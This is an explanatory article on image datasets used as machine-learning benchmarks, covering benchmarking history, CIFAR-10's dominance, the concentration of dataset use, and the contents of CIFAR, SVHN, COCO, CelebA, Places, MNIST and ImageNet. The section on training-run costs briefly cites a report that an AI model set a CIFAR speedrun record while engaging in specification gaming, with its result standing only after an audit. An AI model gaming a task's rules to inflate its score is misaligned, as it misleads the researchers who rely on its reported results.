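# Standard Image Datasets as Machine Learning Benchmarks: Contents, Uses and Limits

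## What a benchmark is and how a few image datasets became the default

Standard image datasets are public collections of pictures on which machine learning researchers train, test and compare their methods. The best known include CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), COCO (everyday scenes with several objects in them), CelebA (faces of celebrities), Places (kinds of location, such as kitchens and beaches) and ImageNet (a far larger collection of pictures of all sorts of objects). A dataset becomes a benchmark when researchers give it a fixed task and scoring rule and compare methods by their scores. It becomes a default benchmark when researchers use it because others do, often for tasks it was not built for. CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, is the clearest example.

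### Images, labels and scores

To a computer, a colour image is a grid of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. That makes 3,072 numbers per image. Each image comes with a label, one of ten words such as "frog", "truck" or "ship". A classifier is a program that takes in an image's numbers and outputs ten scores, one per label. The label with the highest score is its answer.

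Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A small network for CIFAR-10 has about two million weights. During training, a program feeds labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A generator, by contrast, learns from a collection of images and then produces new images that should look like they belong to it. There is no single correct output to check against, so generators need different measures from classifiers.

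A network with millions of weights can memorise the images it trains on, so a high score on those images proves little. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set of separate images, on which they score it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's answer matches the label. An accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 means 9,400 correct answers, while blind guessing among its ten equally common labels would give about 10%.

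A training program randomly chooses the starting weights, the order of the images, and which images to mirror or shift for variety. It derives all these choices from a number called the random seed, so two runs with different seeds produce slightly different networks and scores. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, gives 0.14 percentage points, or 14 test images, as the typical standard deviation between runs. A gain of a tenth of a point from a single run is smaller than that, so it is very weak evidence of an improvement.

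### From punch cards to ImageNet

Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs for reading handwritten characters, but each laboratory tested its program on its own samples, so nobody could say whose method was better. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarking with two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, who tried to compare the methods on the same data. They built a scanner that recorded handwriting on punch cards and asked 50 people to write out the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave 1,800 characters. Then they ran other people's methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it reached 19.6% on the new characters.

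Other laboratories asked for the data, and Highleyman offered to mail a copy to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He warned that the set was incomplete and suitable only as a temporary standard. Bledsoe returned to the data, training his method on the characters of 40 writers and testing it on those of the other ten. This was a careful split because no writer appeared in both sets, and Orr and Kang think it is probably the first documented split into training and test data.

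A funding crisis turned the practice into an institution. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded artificial intelligence research in the 1960s with few conditions, but the results disappointed and the money dried up in the 1970s. In 1986 a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, revived funding with what came to be called the common task framework: a precisely defined task, shared data, a numerical measure of success, and a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to run the evaluations. One early product was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 sentences spoken by 630 people. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, a prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, and TIMIT already had the now-usual split into training and test data.

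Funders could read the scores even if they could not judge the engineering. Researchers complained at first about two tests a year, but before long they were testing themselves every hour. According to Orr and Kang, some laboratories joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. By then, the scores that had started as an audit for funders had become something engineers checked after each change to a program.

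Universities took up the practice at about the same time. In 1987, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), began collecting datasets and offering them for download, and his collection grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and his colleagues derived from NIST data, followed in 1998. LeCun kept a list of the best results on his personal website. *Datasets* reproduces a snapshot of the list from February 1999, in which error rates range from 12% for the simplest method to 0.7% for the best neural network.

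The Netflix Prize of 2006 made competition a goal in itself. Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It published a leaderboard and kept secret the test data that would decide the winner. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used it because the gain in accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort.

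ImageNet combined a very large public dataset, introduced in 2009, with a yearly contest that used part of it from 2010 to 2017. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the contest and almost halved the error rate. Most of the field turned to deep neural networks soon afterwards.

### Why CIFAR-10 won

Krizhevsky had made CIFAR-10 three years before AlexNet, and accounts of its purpose differ slightly. According to *CIFAR-10* (2021), a catalogue page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed it to evaluate deep generative models, and its wide use as a classification benchmark came later. In a passage of his own report reprinted in *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024), Krizhevsky complains that an existing collection of 80 million tiny images lacked reliable labels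 and so was hard to use for object recognition experiments. He wanted to show that a network recognises objects better if it first learns features from unlabelled pictures. The two accounts are compatible, since a model of what images look like in general can supply features to a classifier. He had recognition in mind from the start, though hardly the later competition over tenths of a percentage point.

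Souza and colleagues are the best source on why CIFAR spread. They interviewed seven people, including LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rob Fergus, and surveyed researchers whose papers mention the CIFAR datasets. Fewer than one in ten of the people they contacted completed the survey, which gave them 295 responses. All the respondents had chosen CIFAR at least once, so the survey is good evidence of why users like it but can't show why others avoid it.

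The first reason CIFAR-10 became a default benchmark is that anyone can download it for free from the University of Toronto's website. About 90% of survey respondents rated availability as a very or extremely important reason for choosing it over similar datasets.

CIFAR-10 is also small. Its sixty thousand images of 3,072 numbers each, at one byte per number, take up about 184 megabytes, which fits in any laptop's memory. The interviewees said it filled a gap between MNIST, which had become too easy, and ImageNet, which was too big for quick experiments. It offered natural photographs in ten classes and had roughly as many images as MNIST, so researchers could reuse the networks they already had. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of images over a hundred classes. Bengio recalled that CIFAR-100 was much harder and, as far as he knew, much less used.

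When a dataset comes already split into training and test sets, researchers don't have to decide how to divide it, and readers don't have to wonder whether the split was chosen to improve the score. The split can also change what the score means. In the NIST data behind MNIST, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. MNIST mixed the two. With CIFAR-10, everybody uses the same 10,000 test images. Their labels are public, unlike the ratings that Netflix held back, so anyone can run the test as often as they like. This is convenient, but it also encourages test-set reuse, the habit of choosing models by their scores on the same images used to evaluate them.

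Software removed most of the remaining effort. In torchvision, the image library for the widely used PyTorch framework, the line `torchvision.datasets.CIFAR10("data", train=True, download=True)` fetches the training set, and `train=False` gives the test set. With Jordan's package, one command installs the software and a second trains a classifier to 94% accuracy.

Fast training may matter more than anything else on the list, because developing a method takes many runs. Fergus told Souza and colleagues that researchers need to repeat experiments quickly, and that they could try ideas on CIFAR-10 before moving to something bigger. He doubted that AlexNet would have happened without CIFAR-10. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that designers of later networks did the same, searching for promising designs on CIFAR-10 and then scaling them up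 to ImageNet. This makes sense only if the ranking of methods carries over from the small dataset to the large one, which Hardt says it largely does.

Established datasets become more attractive each year as published results accumulate. A new method has to be compared with earlier ones, and an author using CIFAR-10 can choose from thousands of published results, whereas an author using a new dataset has to run every rival method as well. Comparability and availability tied for first in the survey. *Datasets* points out that a familiar dataset also protects an author from the accusation of having picked data to suit the method.

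Reviewers help keep established datasets in use. According to Orr and Kang, a team usually picks a dataset because it is convenient, the team's model becomes well known, and anyone who later claims to do better has to show it on the same data. People then take frequent use as evidence of quality. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, add that researchers gain credibility by competing on a recognised dataset even where a more specific one would suit the problem better. Teaching also brings in new users. In the survey by Souza and colleagues, 193 of the 295 respondents (65%) had first met CIFAR-10 as students, and most of those in academia used it in their own courses.

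### What a training run costs

CIFAR-10 studies usually use ResNet-18, a network of moderate size. In *cifar10-airbench*, the public code repository for his paper, Jordan reports that a standard training run takes seven minutes and ends at 96.0% accuracy on one Nvidia A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. The paper itself uses a figure of five minutes. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, seven minutes on an A100 costs about 23 cents.

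Specialists have cut the time much further, competing under their own rules to reach 94% accuracy. That was the target in a Stanford speed competition that ran from 2017 to 2020, and it is also the accuracy that one early test found for a human. Fulcrum, a group that measures how well AI systems do research, lists the more recent records in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. An AI model set the fastest of these, which stood at 1.828 seconds after Fulcrum audited the model's solution.

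| Training method | Mean accuracy | Time on one A100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 7 minutes | Jordan, repository |
| Fast method for 96%, 2024 paper | 96.05% | 46.3 seconds | Jordan |
| Fast method for 96%, later version | 96.00% | 27.3 seconds | Jordan, repository |
| Fast method for 94%, 2024 paper | 94.01% | 3.29 seconds | Jordan |
| Fast method for 94%, later version | 94.01% | 2.59 seconds | Jordan, repository |
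| Hiverge's method | 94% | 1.98 seconds | Fulcrum |
| AI model's revision of Hiverge's method | 94% | 1.828 seconds | Fulcrum |

These records make the methods look somewhat better than they are. In Jordan's 2024 paper, timing starts when the program first accesses the training data, after the processor has warmed up, and the 3.29 seconds exclude a one-time preparation of the code that can take several minutes. The rules also allow the network to process several shifted and mirrored copies of each test image and average the results. Without this averaging, the method for 94% reaches 93.2%. A newcomer with an ordinary network can expect training to take minutes.

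Shorter training times matter when answering a question takes many runs. Jordan calculates that, given the usual variation between seeds, a researcher needs about 133 runs to confirm a 0.02-percentage-point improvement in accuracy at the customary 5% significance level. Those runs take 11.1 hours of processor time at five minutes each, but only 7.3 minutes with his fastest method. In a more extreme case, a 2022 study by Ilyas and colleagues trained three million networks to work out how single training images affect a model's answers. At that study's speed of 34 seconds per network, this would take more than three years on one A100, and the same experiment would be impractical on a large dataset.

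Better hardware alone explains little of the drop in the resources needed to train on CIFAR-10. The best result of 2011 was 80.5% accuracy, and its training used 26 times as many arithmetic operations as Jordan's method uses to reach 94%.

### How much of the field rests on a few datasets

Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers include CIFAR-10 evaluations, citing Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and scores created by researchers at Facebook AI Research. He notes that the count leaves out the many evaluations behind each paper and all the engineering work that never led to a paper. Jordan, citing the same catalogue, mentions thousands of research projects a year.

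Souza and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, for articles from 2010 to 2022 that name an image dataset of this kind in the title, abstract or keywords. Of the 28,393 articles they analysed, 19.9% name ImageNet and 15.4%, or roughly 4,400, name CIFAR-10. The total is much lower than Hardt's, largely because most authors mention their test data only in the body of the paper. In their somewhat larger initial sample, ImageNet, MNIST, COCO and CIFAR-10 together account for 63% of the publications.

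Researchers kept using CIFAR-10 after the end of 2014, by which time the best networks misclassified 3 to 4% of its test images, compared with an estimated 6% for people. After that date, papers that name only CIFAR-10 drew no more scientific citations than papers on other datasets, but over the whole period they drew about 52% more citations from patents. Souza and colleagues take this as a sign that people doing applied work value a quick and familiar test, though their statistics cannot rule out that other differences between the papers explain the extra patent citations.

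Koch and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of how concentrated dataset use is. In June 2021 they downloaded the whole Papers With Code catalogue, which assigns papers to tasks such as image generation or face recognition, and tracked dataset use from 2015 to 2020. To measure concentration, they kept the 133 broad tasks with more than 34 papers each, which left 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets.

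Their yardstick is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Let x₁ to xₙ be the number of times that papers on a task use each of n datasets, and let x̄ be the average. The coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of datasets and scales the sum:

G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2n²x̄)

Koch and colleagues multiply this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if a task has four datasets and 100 uses, with 70 going to one dataset and 10 to each of the others, the sum over all pairs is 360, the divisor is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G is 0.45. The correction raises it to 0.60.

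That is the median concentration Koch and colleagues found across tasks for 2020. Using a statistical model that holds each task's size and age constant, they estimated that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Computer vision followed the general trend, while the rise was weaker in language processing.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, found a similar pattern in the same catalogue using a simpler count. The most popular 5% of vision datasets appear in as many papers as the other 95%. They also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the neglected ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared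 with a fifth of the neglected ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no visible difference. With only 40 datasets, the comparison only suggests what might help a dataset spread.

Both groups rely on Papers With Code, an incomplete catalogue. In a spot check, Ott and colleagues estimated that it held about a third of the record-setting results in the literature. Koch and colleagues found that the papers it misses tend to have little influence. If those papers also use more obscure datasets, the field as a whole is less concentrated than the coefficient suggests.

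Papers often borrow datasets that were introduced for a different task. Koch and colleagues measured how often this happened for each task and found a median of 57.8% across all tasks, 71.9% in computer vision and only 27.4% in language processing. In the median vision task, datasets built for that task make up 53.3% of those in use, but papers use them less often than borrowed ones. Image generation is an extreme case, where just 7.49% of papers evaluated on data made for image generation.

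Borrowing a dataset from another task can be harmless. Researchers sometimes add annotations that fit the new task and sometimes import the dataset unchanged, but the catalogue does not record which they did. Koch and colleagues do not call the practice bad in itself, but it puts construct validity in doubt, meaning the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. Anyone who tests a generator on CIFAR-10 should explain why ten classes of thumbnail photographs are a fair sample of what the generator is for, since the dataset's wide use does not show that they are.

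The popular datasets also come from few places. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses that Koch and colleagues could trace to an institution. That count leaves out CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the database of affiliations did not contain Krizhevsky's report. With those two included, seven institutions account for more than half. Large datasets are expensive to make, and some need data that only a big company or a rich university can get, so some concentration is unsurprising. But it means that a small number of groups, mostly in Western countries, chose the pictures and categories that other researchers use to test their methods.

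## What the datasets contain

The choice of where to look for images, which to keep and what to record about them determines what a dataset's labels mean and which questions researchers can use it to answer. For instance, the "airplane" class in CIFAR-10 includes a surprising number of stealth bombers because its images came from web searches for terms that WordNet, a dictionary-like database, lists as kinds of airplane.

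### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both datasets and named them after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which paid for the work. They took the pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million that colleagues at MIT and New York University had gathered over six months. According to Krizhevsky's *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), the collectors entered every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, into several search engines. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They also kept the search term as a rough label for each picture, but it was often wrong.

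Krizhevsky paid students to weed out the mistakes. Each student took one class, such as "ship", and looked through all the pictures found under that word and its hyponyms, which name narrower kinds of the same thing ("cargo ship", "ocean liner", "frigate"). Following an instruction sheet, students judged whether they would be likely to use the class name if asked what the main object was. They had to reject line drawings and any picture with two equally prominent objects, but could accept odd angles, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds. They were to leave out doubtful pictures, because a wrong inclusion did more harm than a wrong exclusion. The students earned an hourly wage, so they had no reason to rush. The researchers checked every label themselves and removed the duplicates they found.

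CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 pictures in each of ten classes, nearly all showing a single, recognisable object. A random 5,000 from each class are in the training set and the other 1,000 are in the test set. There is no official validation set for choosing settings, so a careful researcher has to hold back some of the training images. The classes are also narrower than their names suggest. "Automobile" includes saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

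Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) showed how narrow some classes are in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, where they recovered the search term for every picture by tracing it to its exact copy in Tiny Images. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber", which accounts for about 9% of the class (0.92% of the whole dataset), and "stealth_fighter" accounts for another 8%. Among the 25 most common terms they list for the class, searches for military aircraft account for about 40% of the airplanes and searches for airliners for 34%. Fewer than 1% of the airplanes come from the word "airplane" itself.

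Other classes are just as lopsided. The most common search term for "bird" is "cassowary", and at least a third of the birds come from searches for flightless species. A fifth of the horses come from searches for three spellings of "Lipizzaner", an Austrian breed of riding horse. About half of the frogs come from searches for toads. This is probably because each noun in WordNet had its own search and its own quota of results, so a kind of animal with several names got several quotas, even if people rarely see it. These shares are approximate, since a search for one sort of airplane can return another, and the students only checked that it was an airplane.

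The training and test sets have the same mix of images because the split is random, and the overall score doesn't show what that mix is. Somebody who needs a model to recognise airliners or songbirds should sort the test images by search term and score each group separately.

The binary version of CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky documents on the dataset's web page, stores each image as 3,073 bytes. The first byte is the class label and the rest are pixel values. For a picture of a stealth bomber, the first byte is 0, the code for "airplane". The record doesn't include the type of airplane, its position in the frame, who took the photograph or whether the student who labeled it hesitated.

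CIFAR-100 was made by the same procedure and has 600 pictures in each of 100 classes, 500 for training and 100 for testing. Every picture has a fine label, such as "lizard", and a coarse label for its superclass, such as "reptiles", which also includes crocodiles, dinosaurs, snakes and turtles. With both labels, a researcher can count how often a model confuses classes within a superclass, such as lizards and snakes, and how often it confuses classes from different superclasses, such as lizards and lamps. The 20 superclasses are a convenience. One groups mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, although Krizhevsky acknowledges on the web page that they aren't really either.

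CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, for example, and Krizhevsky suggested using such pictures as negative examples for CIFAR-10. Besides recognition, researchers now use CIFAR-10 to test small image generators, unlearning methods (which try to remove the influence of chosen training examples) and resistance to altered images. CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, which its creators have since retracted over sensitive content, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes, so nobody can now extend CIFAR-10 from an official copy of its source.

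### SVHN

SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains more than 600,000 labelled digits from Google Street View photographs. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced the dataset. The researchers, who worked at Google and Stanford, wanted programs to read house numbers so that Google could place addresses more accurately on its maps and point the Street View camera at the right building. They also wanted a harder successor to MNIST, whose digits computers could by then read about as well as people.

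The team ran a detector over Street View images from towns and cities in various countries to find patches resembling house numbers. They set its threshold low to catch more than the clearest numbers, and accepted many false alarms as a result. Of the patches that human screeners saw, 99% contained no house number. The screeners, who were hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also marked the position of each digit in the genuine numbers and typed in its value.

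SVHN comes in two formats. The full-number format has colour patches at their original sizes, with a box around each digit. The cropped format has a 32 by 32 pixel image of each digit, made by extending its box to a square and rescaling it. A network built for CIFAR-10 can therefore process the cropped digits without changes, and most general tests of learning methods use this format.

Rescaling hides large differences in quality. Netzer and colleagues report that the digits were between 9 and 403 pixels tall in the original photographs, with a median of 28. Enlarging a 9-pixel digit more than threefold to fill the square blurs it, even though the resulting image is the same size as the others. People also struggle with small digits. When some of the researchers tried to read the digits their best model had got wrong, they correctly read 82% of those up to 25 pixels tall and all of those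 over 100.

The square crops can also include parts of neighbouring digits. Stanford's *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*, the official download page, warns of distracting digits at the sides. If the house number is 1600, the crop for the 6 will often show part of the 1 and part of a 0, but the only correct label is 6.

The dataset has 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing, plus an "extra" set of 531,131 more for training. To collect so many extra digits, the team raised the detector's threshold considerably. This increased the share of genuine numbers among its detections fivefold, which saved a lot of screening, but the detector found only about half as many of the numbers in the photographs. It mostly missed the hard ones, so the extra set is easier than the other two.

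Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 33,402 complete house numbers for training, 13,068 for testing and 202,353 extra. They average 2.2, 2.0 and 2.6 digits respectively. The training and extra sets together contain more than eight times as many digits as the training set alone, so a paper has to state which it used for training.

In the full-number format, the record for the house number 1600 consists of a file name and four boxes, each with a position, a size and a digit, according to the description on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data. The cropped format stores the same number as four separate pictures with one label each, and doesn't record that they belong together or in what order. Stanford's files label the digit 0 as 10, while Hugging Face's copy labels it 0, so using one version with a program written for the other can cause errors.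 Neither format gives the street, town or country.

Researchers still use SVHN to test digit recognition, usually as a second dataset alongside CIFAR-10. They also use it to test how models trained on CIFAR-10 handle images unlike their training data.

### COCO

A picture search for "bike" mostly returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the frame. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) calls such pictures iconic and argues that the recognition systems of the time performed fairly well on them but poorly on, for example, a bicycle half hidden in the background. The paper's dataset, Common Objects in Context, was meant to supply the harder pictures. The team came from several universities and companies, and Microsoft paid for the labelling.

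The researchers first collected 272 candidate categories from earlier datasets, a list of frequent words for visible objects, and children aged four to eight, who were asked to name everything they saw indoors and outdoors. The researchers then scored each category for how common, useful and varied it was, dropped those for which they were unlikely to find 5,000 examples, and settled on 91.

The COCO team collected images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site popular with amateurs, by searching for pairs of objects. A search for "dog" tends to return portraits of dogs, but "dog + car" returns everyday scenes, usually with many other objects. The team also paired objects with places and took at most five photographs by the same person from a short period. On average, a COCO image shows 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories. Only 10% of the images contain objects from just one category, compared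 with over 60% in ImageNet's detection data and in PASCAL VOC, the leading detection dataset before COCO.

Mechanical Turk workers labelled the pictures in three stages. First, eight workers per image marked which categories were present. The categories were sorted into 11 broader groups, so a worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and horses together. One worker's mark was enough for a category to count. Eight more workers then put a cross on every example of each category. Finally, a single worker traced the outline of each object, which took about 80 seconds on average. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for this stage, and three to five other workers judged every outline before the researchers accepted it.

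When a COCO image showed more than ten or so objects of one kind, such as bananas on a lorry, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them and painted over the rest as a single "crowd" region. COCO is therefore a poor source of exact counts for crowded pictures. The official scoring program ignores the crowd regions.

Lin and colleagues estimate that, with eight workers per image, the first stage of COCO's labelling caught over 99% of the categories present. A missing label in COCO is therefore good evidence that the object is absent, which is unusual. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, a picture labelled "dog" may well have a car in the background.

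That inference works only for the 80 categories Lin and colleagues released. They never collected outlines for the other eleven. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were too numerous, and blenders and hairbrushes were too rare. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous, and workers confused plates with bowls and desks with dining tables. The released files keep the original numbering, so the category codes run up to 90 with ten gaps, which regularly cause programming errors.

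Later writers have confused the planned contents of COCO with what was released. The original paper's abstract gives the planned figures of 91 categories and 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still repeats them. *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the released figures of 80 object categories and 1.5 million objects, with more than 200,000 of 330,000 images labelled. It also lists 91 categories of "stuff", a later addition for things without clear edges such as grass and sky, and the repeated number adds to the confusion.

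The 2014 release has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. The training and validation images contain 886,000 outlined objects. The organisers withhold the test labels and score submissions on their own server. Lin and colleagues planned to double all three sets in 2015, but the public labels still cover only the original 123,287 training and validation images. The current version, from 2017, divides the same images differently, into about 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. A model trained on both the 2014 training and validation sets has therefore also been trained on the 2017 validation images.

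A COCO photograph might show a man in a hat and glasses leading a dog past a parked car and a shop door. Its record has an outline, a rectangle and a category for each of the man, the dog and the car. It may also have the positions of the man's joints, which annotators later marked for 250,000 people. It has no outline for the hat, the glasses or the door. Each picture comes with five captions by different people, and one of them may well mention the hat. A program that checks a model's description against the object labels alone cannot confirm that the hat is there.

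COCO is the standard test for detecting objects and tracing their outlines. Because it includes captions, it is also a standard test for systems that describe pictures or generate them from written descriptions.

### CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong to train and test a system that predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat". The pictures came from CelebFaces, an existing face recognition dataset that already identified the person in each picture. A professional labelling company then answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each picture and marked five key points on the face. CelebA has about 200,000 pictures, and therefore about eight million answers.

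Some of the 40 attributes are factual, such as eyeglasses, neckties and hats. Others, such as "attractive", "big nose", "chubby" and "young", depend heavily on the labeller's judgment. Liu and colleagues' system matched the labels 99% of the time on eyeglasses but only 66% of the time on "oval face", which suggests that the labellers had no clear idea of what an oval face was. Like the other attributes, "male" is labelled yes or no, and "no" covers everyone else. None of the attributes records race, and the closest is "pale skin".

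Many attributes in CelebA are correlated. When Liu and colleagues grouped them by how their network represented them, "attractive" was grouped with "heavy makeup". A model can use these correlations to predict one attribute from another, which makes CelebA well suited to studying shortcuts and unequal errors.

The pictures in CelebA are less varied than you might expect from their number. They show about 10,000 people, with about 20 pictures of each, and Liu and colleagues say that professional photographers took them. For comparison, they collected 3,876 face photos that ordinary people had taken with their phones, which they treat as a different kind of data. A high score on CelebA is weak evidence that a model will work well on pictures from passport booths or doorbell cameras.

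Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by person. They used the first 8,000 people, with 160,000 pictures, for training, the next 1,000 to fit the last stage of their system, and the remaining 1,000 for testing. The second group now serves as the validation set. These figures are rounded, and the files that users download contain 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people. Nobody appears in more than one group, so a model can't score well by memorising individual faces, but the official split also can't show whether a model recognises a person it has seen in training.

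The pictures come in two versions, raw and aligned. *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017) uses the raw photographs because its system also has to find the face. Most other papers use the aligned version, in which each picture is cropped to 178 by 218 pixels with the face upright and centred. Alignment makes the task easier, but a system in use would have to align the pictures itself.

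One test picture in the paper by Liu and colleagues shows a woman with a fringe, brown hair, pale skin, narrow eyes and high cheekbones. If the labellers agreed with that description, her record has a "yes" for each of these five attributes and a "no" for "male". It also has the coordinates of her eyes, nose and the corners of her mouth, and a number that links the picture to others of her. It doesn't include her name, her age in years or how sure the labellers were, and none of the 40 attributes is eye colour.

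CelebA is used for attribute prediction and is also popular for testing face generators, since its faces are all centred and therefore easier to generate. Fairness studies use its attributes to compare error rates between groups. Researchers also use its identity numbers in unlearning, where they can try to remove the influence of every picture of one person from a model.

### Places

Places is a dataset of photographs labelled by the whole setting, such as a kitchen, instead of the objects in it. Bolei Zhou and colleagues, most of them at MIT, introduced it in 2014 to give scene recognition a dataset on the scale of ImageNet. *Places* (2016) describes the enlarged collection of about ten million photographs.

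The team took its list of scenes from SUN, an earlier and much smaller scene dataset, and searched the web for each name combined with hundreds of adjectives. "Messy kitchen" and "sunny kitchen" bring up different pictures, so the adjectives served much the same purpose as the object pairs in COCO. Mechanical Turk workers then went through the pictures twice, first picking out those that showed the named scene and then throwing out the remaining bad ones. For the enlarged version, the team also trained a classifier on the accepted pictures and used it to find more candidates for people to check.

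Researchers use two main selections from this collection. Places205, from 2014, has 205 categories and about 2.5 million training images, with at least 5,000 in every category. Places365, from 2016, has 365 categories. Its standard version has fewer training images, about 1.8 million, because it includes at most 5,000 per category. A larger "challenge" version has about eight million.

Scores on Places205 and Places365 are not comparable. A random guess is right 0.49% of the time with 205 categories and 0.27% of the time with 365, and the longer list contains more similar categories that a model can confuse. Readers need to know which version a paper used, so a result reported only as "on Places" is incomplete.

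The record for each photograph in Places contains only a file name and a single category number. A photograph of an open-plan flat with a cooker at one end and a sofa at the other might be labelled "kitchen". A model that answers "living room" is then marked wrong, although most people would accept the answer. Some categories differ mainly in what people use the place for. A hotel room and a bedroom can look identical, so some errors on Places occur because the picture alone doesn't show which category is correct.

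Researchers still use Places mainly for scene recognition. They also adapt networks trained on it to other tasks in which the surroundings matter, and use its pictures as backgrounds or as unfamiliar images for models trained on objects.

### MNIST and ImageNet for comparison

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. Each digit is centred on a blank background with no other digits beside it, so MNIST lacks nearly all the difficulties of SVHN. It is so easy that a method that fails on it probably contains a programming error, and success on it is very weak evidence that a method is good.

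The full ImageNet contains over 14 million labelled images, filed under WordNet nouns as in Tiny Images. In papers, "ImageNet" nearly always means the subset used in the 2012 contest, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers usually report scores on the validation images because the organisers held back the test labels. The images are large photographs of varying size, and many categories are narrow, such as individual dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has about one twenty-fourth as many training images, each with far less detail.

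| Dataset | Makers and year | Source of images | Size in pixels | Official split | Labels for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | University of Toronto, 2009 | Web searches, via Tiny Images | 32 × 32 | 50,000 training; 10,000 test | One of 10 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | University of Toronto, 2009 | Web searches, via Tiny Images | 32 × 32 | 50,000 training; 10,000 test | One of 100 classes and one of 20 superclasses |
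| SVHN (cropped) | Google and Stanford, 2011 | Street View | 32 × 32 | 73,257 training; 26,032 test; 531,131 extra | One digit |
| COCO (2014 split) | Microsoft and several universities, 2014 | Flickr | Varies | 82,783 training; 40,504 validation; 40,775 test | Outlines of objects in 80 categories; five captions |
| CelebA (aligned) | Chinese University of Hong Kong, 2014 | Celebrity photographs | 178 × 218 | 162,770 training; 19,867 validation; 19,962 test | 40 yes/no attributes; five key points; identity |
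| Places205 | MIT, 2014 | Web searches | Varies, often 256 × 256 | 2.5 million training; 20,500 validation; 41,000 test | One of 205 scenes |
| Places365 (standard) | MIT, 2016 | Web searches | Varies, often 256 × 256 | 1.8 million training; 36,500 validation; 328,500 test | One of 365 scenes |
| MNIST | LeCun and colleagues, 1998 | Handwriting samples | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 training; 10,000 test | One digit |
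| ImageNet (2012 contest) | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, 2009 | Web searches | Varies | 1.2 million training; 50,000 validation; 100,000 test | One of 1,000 classes |

### Which dataset suits which question

CIFAR-10 is a good first test of whether a change to a network or its training helps at all, because the runs are short. CIFAR-100 is better when the methods being compared all score close to 100% on CIFAR-10, or when it matters whether the mistakes are near misses. SVHN is a useful second test on the same hardware, but settings don't always transfer to it. For example, randomly mirroring training images does no harm to pictures of frogs, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a correctly formed digit.

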